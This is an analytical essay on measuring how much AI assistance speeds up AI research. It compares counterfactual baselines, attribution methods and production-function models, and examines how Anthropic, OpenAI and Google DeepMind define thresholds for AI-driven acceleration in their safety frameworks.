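Attributing part of a speed-up to AI means comparing a company with a counterfactual, an imagined version of the same company with less AI help. People imagine that version in different ways. Even if Anthropic published all its data and outsiders could see exactly how fast its models were improving, they could still disagree about how much of that pace came from AI.

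People use at least three counterfactuals when they attribute a speed-up to AI, and they seldom say which one they mean. In one, the company loses its AI tools today. In another, it never adopted them. In a third, it still uses the version it had a year ago.

### One lab, three answers

Take an invented lab with 1,000 researchers. Its AI tools let each of them do 2.4 times as much as a researcher did before such tools existed, so the lab does the work of 2,400 unassisted people. (This counts research work, not progress.)

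If the lab switched off its AI tools tonight, it would do less than 1,000 people's work, because its researchers would be out of practice at writing code by hand and would have to maintain a lot of code that no person wrote. If each did 0.8 times as much as an unassisted researcher used to, the lab would do 800 people's work, and today's output would be 3 times that.

A lab that never adopted AI would have kept those skills, and it would probably have hired more people. If it hired 500 extra researchers with the money the real lab spends on running its models, it would do the work of 1,500 people. The real lab does 1.6 times that much.

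If a lab with 1,000 researchers still had last year's model, each researcher might produce twice their old output, and the lab would do the work of 2,000 people. The real lab does 1.2 times as much work as that hypothetical lab.

| Version of the lab | Researchers | Work per researcher | Total work | Real lab's work as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lab | 1,000 | 2.4 | 2,400 | – |
| AI withdrawn today | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 3.0 |
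| AI never adopted | 1,500 | 1.0 | 1,500 | 1.6 |
| AI frozen at last year's version | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 1.2 |

The lab's managers could truthfully tell a journalist that AI had tripled their output or that it had raised it by a fifth.

The 500 extra hires are the least certain number in the table. A lab without AI help might have had worse models, earned less and hired fewer people. If it could afford only 800 researchers, the multiple would be 3 instead of 1.6. The withdrawal figure also depends on timing, because it would fall from 3 towards 2.4 as people regained their old skills over some months.

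### Which comparison people make

Staff surveys usually ask how output would change if AI were taken away. When Anthropic's researchers estimated in March 2026 that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, they had to imagine doing their current jobs without AI. Some may have pictured their first week without the tools, and others may have remembered how they worked in 2023.

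Ryan Greenblatt uses a stricter definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this definition, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. This removes some ambiguity because it expresses the value of AI in a familiar unit, the speed at which people work. Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help that much.

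A company can directly measure the effect of withdrawing AI tools by taking them away from some staff, but the people who rely on AI most are the least willing to work without it. If they refuse to take part, the trial understates how much AI helps.

Freezing AI assistance at last year's model is easier to test, since few people would refuse to use an older model for a month. A company could randomly assign staff to the old or new version and compare how much they finish. The result would show how much each new model adds, which determines whether a feedback loop is gaining strength. It would show little about the total speed-up from AI, because a lab could get enormous help from AI but only slightly more from this year's model than from last year's.

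To tell whether a speed-up would have happened anyway, researchers need to compare actual progress with that of a lab that never adopted AI. Nobody can observe such a lab, because every leading developer uses its own models. Researchers have to estimate its pace by extending the trend from before AI was much help, and then decide whether that trend would have continued.

### Help and acceleration

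A progress multiplier compares a company's rate of progress with and without AI on the same date, while an acceleration is a change in that rate between two dates. AI can help a lot without causing any acceleration, if it already helped as much at the earlier date.

Suppose that a year ago AI made a company's progress 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI, and that the figure is now 1.8. The speed-up from AI has grown by a factor of 1.8/1.2, or 1.5. If the company's pace has doubled over the year, other causes must account for the remaining factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. On a logarithmic scale, AI is responsible for 58% of the doubling. Using the full 1.8 would give 85%, which is too high because it includes the speed-up AI already provided a year ago.

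The share can also exceed 100%. If the company's pace without AI had fallen by a fifth over the year because good ideas had become harder to find, AI's help would have to grow 2.5-fold for the overall pace to double. On a logarithmic scale, AI would then account for 132% of the doubling and the other causes for minus 32%.

Any percentage of a speed-up attributed to AI needs a start date. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Both claims can be true because the share depends on which months the analyst compares.

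### What "80% of a doubling" means

There are three reasonable ways to turn "the pace doubled, and 80% of that is due to AI" into a multiplier.

The most direct method is to add AI's contribution to the old pace. The pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1, so with AI as the only change, progress would have been 1.8 times as fast as before.

But someone who asks how fast progress would be today without AI would subtract 0.8 from the current pace of 2, leaving 1.2. The current pace is only 1.67 times that. AI's share is the same, but the multiplier is smaller because 1.2 already includes the other causes.

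A logarithmic share avoids this problem. If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply, an 80% logarithmic share of a twofold speed-up gives AI a multiplier of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. AI's multiplier is the same whether the analyst adds AI to the old pace or removes it from the new one.

The choice hardly matters for a doubling, because the uncertainty about the pace itself is much larger. It matters a great deal for bigger speed-ups:

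| Measured speed-up, 80% due to AI | AI added to the old pace | AI removed from today's pace | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.8 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 5× | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10× | 8.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

At a tenfold speed-up, the same 80% share could mean that AI made progress 3.6 or 8.2 times as fast, so a published share is only useful if it comes with the method used to calculate it.

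### Why shares need not add up

Percentages suggest a pie, with one slice for AI, one for chips and one for staff. That picture fails when the inputs depend on one another. Faster researchers are of limited use if their experiments wait for chips, and extra chips sit idle if nobody has prepared an experiment for them. In this invented example, a lab's old pace is 1.0:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
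|---|---|---|
| Old stock of chips | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| New stock of chips | 1.3 | 2.0 |

AI alone raises the pace from 1.0 to 1.2, and chips alone raise it to 1.3, but together they raise it to 2.0. Crediting each with what it would have done alone gives AI 20% of the speed-up and chips 30%, leaving half unassigned. Crediting each with what would disappear without it gives AI 70% (the pace would fall from 2.0 to 1.3) and chips 80% (from 2.0 to 1.2), which adds up to 150%. Logarithmic shares don't fix this, because they add up to 100% only when the effects multiply, and in that case the combined pace would have been 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, rather than 2.0.

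The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to make such shares add up to 100%. The analyst introduces the causes in every possible order and averages the credit each one gets. AI adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is 45%, and chips get 55%. This divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of any decision the lab could make. Removing AI would remove 70% of the speed-up, so a regulator who wanted to know what would happen without AI should use that figure.

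### Compute that AI pays for

AI help can be the reason a company has more chips, though the example treats the two as separate causes. Better models bring in more customers, and the revenue buys compute for the next model. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster.

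Only some of the compute that this revenue buys results from AI assistance in research, because customers would pay for Claude even if Anthropic's researchers never used it. That share is what Anthropic buys with the extra revenue it earns because internal use made its models better, or ready sooner. A lab that never adopted AI would lack that extra revenue and the chips it paid for. If a lab gave up its AI tools today, it would keep all its chips, so the withdrawal comparison misses this effect and attributes the resulting speed-up to hardware.

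The same effect can also happen faster, without revenue. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more experiments to run, and the company has a reason to move chips from other work into research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training compute does not include the chips that researchers use for experiments.

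Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company responds by doubling its research compute, progress doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute.

Whether AI should get credit for that 45% depends on why the company added the chips. If it added them because AI had made its researchers faster, the whole doubling is attributable to AI, since without AI the company would have had neither gain. If it would have bought them anyway, only 55% of the doubling is attributable to AI. Tadepalli's narrower share suits the post, which concludes that the result supports regulations that restrict research compute. A regulator considering such a limit needs to know how much progress it would prevent, regardless of why the company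 wanted the chips. The broader share is more useful for forecasting a feedback loop, because a company that keeps adding chips in response to AI help will accelerate more than the labour effect alone would suggest.

### Doubling the whole takes more than doubling a part

If a company's overall progress speeds up while its compute growth stays the same, its algorithmic progress must have sped up by more. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 144-fold growth. With compute still growing 4-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 36-fold a year, which is 3.3 times as fast as before on the same scale.

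If compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, algorithmic progress has to become 2 + ln c / ln a times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. The more a company relies on buying chips, the harder it is for AI to double the company's overall pace. If compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve only 2-fold, algorithmic progress would have to be 4 times as fast.

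AI would not have to speed up algorithmic progress as much if other causes contributed. Suppose the total pace doubles, with AI supplying 80% of the increase by improving algorithms and faster growth in compute supplying the rest. Algorithms would then have to improve about 22-fold a year, and compute would have to grow about 6.6-fold. AI would still have made algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast as before, so "80% of a doubling" is a much larger claim about algorithmic research than it first appears.

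Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a similar calculation in a footnote. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 9-fold a year, and doubling that pace means growth of about 81-fold. If compute still grew 3-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

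### What Anthropic's threshold requires

AI developers have to choose among these meanings when they write safety thresholds, and Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, asked whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

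Since then, a developer's models can cross the threshold in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This depends only on what the models can do, so assessing it doesn't require explaining a trend.

The other way is "dramatic acceleration". The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at double the rate of progress that the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also had to be plausible that the doubling was "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

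The April wording could count a company whose progress had not sped up. Suppose ideas become harder to find, so a company's pace without AI falls by half, and AI doubles that reduced pace. The company progresses as fast as before, but twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the two effects might go on cancelling out, leaving the trend unchanged. Version 3.4, in July, added the requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions. It also changed "could lead to" further acceleration to "seems likely to". In its note on the change, Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

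The new wording still doesn't specify the counterfactual. "The rate we'd expect" without AI could mean the old trend, or the pace that today's larger staff and stock of chips would produce without AI. Suppose the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Progress is then exactly twice as fast as the old trend, so the condition holds. But today's staff and chips would produce 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Measured against that baseline, progress is 1.67 times as fast, so the condition fails.

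Anthropic probably means double something closer to the old trend. If it meant double what today's staff and chips could achieve without AI, the doubling would be due to AI by definition, and there would be little point in asking separately whether it was. The company could remove the doubt by stating its baseline.

The policy requires only that a large AI contribution be plausible, so anyone who says that a doubled pace does not cross the threshold has to show that such a contribution is implausible. Anthropic took on that task in April, when its system card for Mythos Preview attributed the above-trend gains specifically to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic held the overall conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

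Anthropic can also meet the threshold with a forecast, because the policy covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company therefore doesn't have to wait for a lagging benchmark trend. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on the models it expected to build. With a forecast, though, both sides of the comparison are guesses, because nobody can observe either the future pace or the pace without AI.

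The wording of the threshold has practical consequences. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it and significantly redacts the Risk Report that covers the model, it must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and let them publish their assessment. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

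### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Like Greenblatt's definition, this expresses AI help in terms of human labour, and it requires no particular pace of progress.

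The higher level, Critical, covers models that can improve themselves recursively. One sign would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The second sign requires AI to be the cause of the speed-up, but the definition doesn't specify what evidence would show this.

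The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and, as a result, AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that works to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost, whatever the pace of progress.

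| Threshold | Required pace | Must AI be the cause? | Proof of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the pace expected without AI | Yes, substantially | Plausible |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Also double the fastest earlier pace | Yes, substantially | Plausible |
| Anthropic, replacing its researchers | None | No trend to explain | None |
| OpenAI, High | None | AI must help like a skilled assistant | No set standard |
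| OpenAI, Critical (by pace) | Five times the 2024 pace, for months | Yes | No set standard |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially above historical rates | Yes | No set standard |
| Google DeepMind, automation | None | No trend to explain | None |

Requiring a large speed-up can partly make up for the lack of a standard for proving that AI caused it. With compute growing 4-fold and algorithms improving 3-fold a year, a company would have to increase its training compute 48-fold in a year to double its pace through chips alone. That is far beyond current growth, but chips could plausibly supply a good part of a doubling for one generation of models. Reaching five times the pace through chips alone would take about an 83,000-fold increase in a year, so hardly anyone would doubt that something other than spending was responsible. But this evidence would appear only after the pace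 had lasted several months, and by then OpenAI's models would have advanced by several generations.

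## Separating AI help from more staff and more compute

To tell whether its models have doubled the pace of its research, a developer has to estimate how fast the same staff and chips would have gone without them. Economists handle problems of this kind with a production function, an equation that predicts output from the inputs. A simple one for AI research is

g = θ × (H × u)^λ × X^μ × S^(−δ)

- g is the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning the growth rate of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale.
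- H is the headcount of researchers and engineers.
- u is the uplift from AI, so H × u is the amount of research labour, counted in people working without AI.
- X is experiment compute, the operations that researchers spend on trying out ideas. It leaves out the training run of the finished model.
- S is the efficiency gain the developer has already achieved.
- λ and μ are elasticities. One per cent more labour raises the pace by about λ per cent, and one per cent more experiment compute raises it by about μ per cent.
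- δ measures diminishing returns. If δ is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the pace falls unless the inputs grow.
- θ is a constant for everything else. It cancels out in any comparison of the same developer at two dates.

Analysts often assume that λ and μ add up to 1, so that doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace.

### A doubling without any AI help

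Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer has λ = 0.4, μ = 0.6 and no diminishing returns. Over a year it hires until it has 1.5 times the staff, and it gives them 2.5 times the experiment compute. Its pace rises by a factor of

1.5^0.4 × 2.5^0.6 = 1.18 × 1.73 = 2.04

The pace has about doubled without any help from AI. Suppose the staff also began using AI that year and it gave them an uplift of 2. That multiplies the pace by 2^0.4, or 1.32, bringing it to 2.69 times the original pace.

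| Change over the year | Effect on the pace | Share of the speed-up (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× the staff | 1.18× | 16% |
| 2.5× the experiment compute | 1.73× | 56% |
| Uplift of 2 | 1.32× | 28% |
| All three | 2.69× | 100% |

In this example, AI doubles each researcher's output but accounts for little more than a quarter of the acceleration. This share depends on the elasticities. If they are swapped, to 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for compute, the added staff and chips alone give a 1.84× acceleration and AI's share rises to 41%.

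Diminishing returns also affect AI's share of the speed-up. Suppose δ is 0.15 and the developer's methods became three times as efficient during the year. This multiplies the pace by 3^(−0.15), or 0.85, so staff and chips alone would have given 1.73× and the measured speed-up is 2.28×. AI still multiplies the pace by 1.32, but its share of the speed-up is now 34%, because some of the added staff and chips only offset the diminishing returns.

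The equation also overstates what hiring adds, because it treats doubling the number of researchers as equivalent to doubling the speed of the existing ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers the extra people much less useful than the extra speed. A larger team has to spend more time dividing up the work and keeping each other informed. An analyst who gives hiring the same elasticity as speed will therefore credit too much progress to hiring and too little to AI.

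### Working back from the pace

If an outsider knew the pace, the staff and the experiment compute, the equation could be solved for uplift:

u = [pace ratio ÷ (staff ratio^λ × compute ratio^μ)]^(1/λ)

The uplift is what remains after accounting for added staff and compute. The exponent 1/λ magnifies every error in this calculation. In the illustration λ is 0.4, so the exponent is 2.5. If the measured pace is 2.3× instead of 2.69×, the calculated uplift is 1.4, and if it is 3.1×, the calculated uplift is 2.9. An error of about 15% in either direction therefore changes the result from AI raising everyone's output by 40% to AI nearly tripling it. Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview differed by more than a factor of two depending on the breakpoint.

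Leaving out diminishing returns causes a similar error. An analyst who saw the 2.28× above and assumed δ was zero would calculate an uplift of 1.3 when the true uplift was 2.

For these reasons, people who want to know AI's share usually estimate the uplift directly from surveys, code counts or randomised trials of AI tools, then use the elasticity to convert it into progress.

### Anthropic's conversion

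Anthropic did this in April 2026 to help explain why it thought Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of its progress. Its staff poll on the model had given a geometric mean uplift of about 4× compared with no AI. Anthropic combined this with its best estimates of "the elasticity of progress to researcher output" and got a progress multiplier below 2. It added that the uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger to reach 2 this way.

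Anthropic did not publish the elasticity, but those two statements are enough to infer one. Ten times 4 is 40. If progress grows as uplift raised to a fixed power ε, then 40^ε = 2, so

ε = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and the progress multiplier at the surveyed uplift is 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Both figures are inferences, and "roughly" leaves some room. If reaching 2 took only five times more uplift the multiplier would be about 1.4, and if it took twenty times more it would be about 1.25.

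This 0.19 is lower than the λ in the production function because it describes overall progress, which also includes growth in training compute. If methods supplied a share w of progress before AI help, the overall multiplier is

M = w × u^λ + (1 − w)

An uplift of 40 gives M = 2 when λ is about 0.30 if w is one half, or about 0.25 if w is two thirds.

### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt finds these numbers hard to accept. His formula for algorithmic progress, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, turns an uplift of 4 into 2.15× faster progress in methods. He assumes that methods supply about two thirds of all progress, so the overall multiplier is about 1.75. That is close to Anthropic's threshold, which an uplift of 5.3 would reach. An uplift of 40, which Anthropic thought it would need, gives about 5.4× overall, although 40 is slightly beyond the range where he trusts the formula.

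He is unsure of the exponents, and thinks that anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour is at least somewhat plausible. The conclusion changes a great deal within that range:

| λ | Share of progress from methods | Overall multiplier at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed for 2× overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 2/3 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.55 | 1/2 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 1.3 | 21 |
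| 0.3 | 1/2 | 1.3 | 39 |

Under the top row's assumptions, Anthropic had passed a doubling in April if its staff were right about the 4×. The bottom row almost exactly matches Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's position is therefore possible on Greenblatt's numbers, but only with the lowest elasticity he allows and a smaller role for methods than he assumes.

Kwa uses the same formula but finds that an uplift of 3.5 would double the pace. That figure is for doubling research progress alone (2^(1/0.55) is 3.5). Greenblatt's 5.3 is the uplift needed to double overall progress, a third of which comes from training compute and isn't sped up by the uplift. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall rate, so 5.3 is the better comparison.

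Greenblatt also doubts the 4× uplift. In April he estimated the true uplift at about 1.55, and he believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question put it nearer to 1.5 than to 4. His formula converts 1.55 into an overall multiplier of about 1.2. He and Anthropic therefore disagree about both the uplift and the elasticity, but the disagreements mostly cancel, and both get a multiplier of 1.2 or 1.3 for the spring of 2026.

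They would not cancel for long. If the uplift tripled from each starting point, Greenblatt's figures would give a multiplier of about 1.9, while Anthropic's implied elasticity would give about 1.6. A low elasticity is also the more comfortable assumption, because reported uplift can then rise a long way before any threshold is close. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model of how uplift turns into progress, or to let outsiders review it privately.

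### Uplift on what?

Part of the dispute may be about what "productivity uplift" means. Greenblatt defines it as how much faster everyone would have to work at everything to gain as much as they do from AI help. He also lists several other possible meanings, including the number of extra unassisted colleagues who would be equally useful, how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and the fraction of the work that AI did.

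Anthropic's staff may have been describing their speed at particular tasks, mostly coding. If coding took half of their time before AI and nothing else sped up, coding 4 times as fast doubles a researcher's output (4^0.5 = 2). Greenblatt's formula then gives an overall multiplier of 1.3. For an overall multiplier of 2, coding would have to be about 28 times faster, which is seven times the surveyed figure and not far from "roughly an order of magnitude". Read this way, Anthropic's numbers and Greenblatt's exponents agree. This is only a guess about what staff had in mind, but a separate survey in the same system card offers some support. Only one of the 18 staff surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and people who got four times as much done at everything would probably have rated it higher.

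The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, does treat the 4× as a figure for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model with three inputs: the current speed-up of coding at the leading AI companies, the time the gain (the speed-up minus one) takes to double, and the speed-up at which a company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were 2× for the current speed-up, five months for the doubling time and 20× for the speed-up in the third input.

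Kokotajlo's 2× is a judgement that lies between much lower and much higher figures. A METR trial found 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR believes is too low because developers who valued AI most were less willing to take part. Greenblatt's private estimate is 1.7× for all research labour, and Anthropic's figure is 4×. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time also rests partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The gain above 1× therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Allowing for the unusually large jump at Mythos Preview lengthens the doubling time to three and a half months, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

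By the same steps, his 2× coding speed-up gives 1.4 times the research output, 1.2 times the pace of algorithmic progress and about 1.14 times the overall pace. Even a 20× coding speed-up, the point at which the company would part with its engineers, gives less than 2× overall. This calculation surely understates the effect, because an AI that good at coding would also help with the rest of research. Kwa estimates that even a 1.3× speed-up of everything except coding would raise a researcher's total uplift by 14%.

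### Whether compute limits the gain

All of these conversions assume that the elasticity of labour is the same regardless of how much labour there is. Under that assumption, enough AI labour can produce any pace of progress on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic expects less because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, which takes compute. Some analysts go further and think a shortage of chips would cap progress.

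A more general production function allows for both views:

g ∝ [λ × (H × u)^ρ + μ × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new symbol σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the equation becomes the simpler one. When σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. When σ is below 1, each is of little use without the other, and adding labour without adding chips brings the pace closer to a limit. The table again uses λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.6, with staff and chips unchanged.

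| Uplift | Pace if σ = 2 | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.74 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.67 |

The three versions differ by less than a tenth at an uplift of 2, which no current measurement of AI progress could detect, but they differ sixfold at an uplift of 40. Evidence about AI's effect so far is therefore little help in predicting whether a shortage of chips will limit that effect later.

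This also weakens the inference that Anthropic's multiplier was 1.3. If labour and compute carry equal weight and σ is 0.5, an uplift of 40 gives a multiplier of 1.95, which fits the statement that reaching 2× would take an uplift about ten times larger than 4×. But under the same assumptions, an uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of 1.6. On this reading, AI help was already substantial in April and had already produced most of the effect it could.

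*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the literature on this dispute. Whitfill and Wu argue that compute and thinking are complements in frontier experiments (σ below 1). Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research would probably not speed up AI progress by itself. Eth and Davidson, by contrast, explore how software improvements could feed on themselves without more hardware. Chan and colleagues conclude that compute shortages could dampen the acceleration but that some speed-up is plausible. Greenblatt thinks σ is close to 1 for increases of less than about thirtyfold and is less sure beyond that.

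There are reasonable arguments both for and against the idea that AI labour can substitute for compute. Some methods help only in large training runs, so even thousands of clever small experiments can't replace one big one. But a team with plenty of AI labour can look for mistakes before it launches an experiment, stop hopeless runs earlier and make its code use the chips better. Better chip use would appear in the equation as more compute, even though the gain came from AI.

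There is also some evidence on substitution between the tasks within a researcher's job. Kwa asked what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies if coding and the rest of research are hard to substitute for each other. If they were perfect complements, and coding had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled, because each piece of code would still need the same amount of other research work. Kwa also considers a σ below 0.5 implausible. At 0.3, engineers would have to write code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it. For any σ from 0.5 to 2, the uplift per researcher stays between 2.75 and 2.91. Kwa puts this narrow range down to luck, because σ has no effect when output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8. These results apply only to tasks within a researcher's job, and the σ between labour and experiment compute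 could be quite different.

In practice the stock of chips grows. Kwa assumes that compute triples each year, which by itself would multiply the pace of research by 3^0.45, or 1.6, each year. If a company got 8 times the compute over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would run 5.1 times as fast. AI would account for a factor of 2 and chips for the other 2.5. Someone who saw the fivefold speed-up and AI agents in use throughout the company would be tempted to attribute most of it to the agents.

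### Why surveys may overstate uplift

Of the inputs that come mostly from people's impressions, uplift affects the answer most. Survey answers, like code counts, can overstate it because AI leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher has 40 hours of important work a week. With AI that work takes 20 hours, and the researcher can't do more of it because the next experiments are waiting for chips. The other 20 hours go to dashboards and extra checks that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, so an honest answer to "how much faster are you?" is 3.5×. But if an hour of hand work on the extras is worth a fifth as much as an hour on the important tasks, the value produced has risen only from 40 to 60, an uplift of 1.5×.

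METR tested for this gap by asking about speed and value separately. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× on three questions about the value of their work. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff, when asked about productivity, think of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which leads to an answer closer to the speed figure. If the ratio in METR's survey applied at Anthropic, its 4× would correspond to an uplift in value of roughly 1.9× to 2.7×. This adjustment is rough because METR's respondents were not Anthropic researchers and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

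Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of 10× or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest figures of any group, possibly because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged their own speed in its earlier trial, though they may have overreacted to that finding.

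Survey answers also depend on wording and timing. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier questionnaire, offered choices such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", which encourages people to count output whether or not it was worth producing. People surveyed just after a strong model arrives are probably thinking about the tasks it has transformed and have not yet noticed what now slows them down.

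Summaries of survey answers can also contain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 and found that the company's summary had counted a missing response as a negative one, which matters in a sample of 16.

Other biases lead people to understate AI's help. Chan and colleagues point out that people grow used to AI and come to expect more before they call something a boost. People may also stop mentioning a task that AI has taken over completely, because it no longer feels like part of the job.

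A survey with a steady bias can still show a trend. If staff always reported twice the true gain, the reported gain would still double at the right intervals, which is how Kokotajlo defends using Anthropic's surveys to estimate growth. But the substitution of low-value tasks probably gets worse as AI improves, because more tasks become easy enough to try. In that case, reported uplift would grow faster than real uplift.

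METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less attached to their own answers. Greenblatt thinks he would learn more from a few employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than from an unbiased poll of people who don't.

### What an outsider would need to know

To fill in the production function for a particular company, an outsider would need a value for every symbol at two dates. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and how that affects progress and oversight. They also judge how easily a company could produce each figure and how sensitive its release would be. Several of the measures closely match the symbols.

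| Symbol | Figure needed | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Researchers by team, without product and business staff | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Partial counts, from sites such as LinkedIn |
| u | Staff estimates of AI help for each kind of task | High | Low | Summary figures from Anthropic |
| u | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Almost nothing |
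| X | Compute for experiments, as distinct from training, internal AI use and customers | Moderate to high | High | Rough outside estimates from spending |
| g and S | Compute needed to reach fixed scores, year by year | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Outside estimates with wide intervals |
| λ and μ | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | No regular figures |

Experiment compute is probably the most important missing figure. Companies plan and track compute closely, so they could report it, but doing so would show competitors how they run their research. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute. The lack of this data complicates METR's attribution of most of Anthropic's 2026 acceleration to AI, which critics dispute because they think growth in research chips explains more of it.

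Splitting compute by use would also help separate the effect of AI assistance from ordinary growth. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used by a company's internal AI agents with the compute used to serve customers. If both grow together, the company may simply be getting bigger. If internal use grows much faster, its researchers are relying more on AI.

Headcount is easy to find but hard to interpret. As long as people do something that AI can't, AI makes each researcher more valuable, so a company that automates research has a reason to hire more researchers instead of fewer. Rising headcount therefore doesn't show that a speed-up came from staff instead of AI, because AI may have prompted the hiring.

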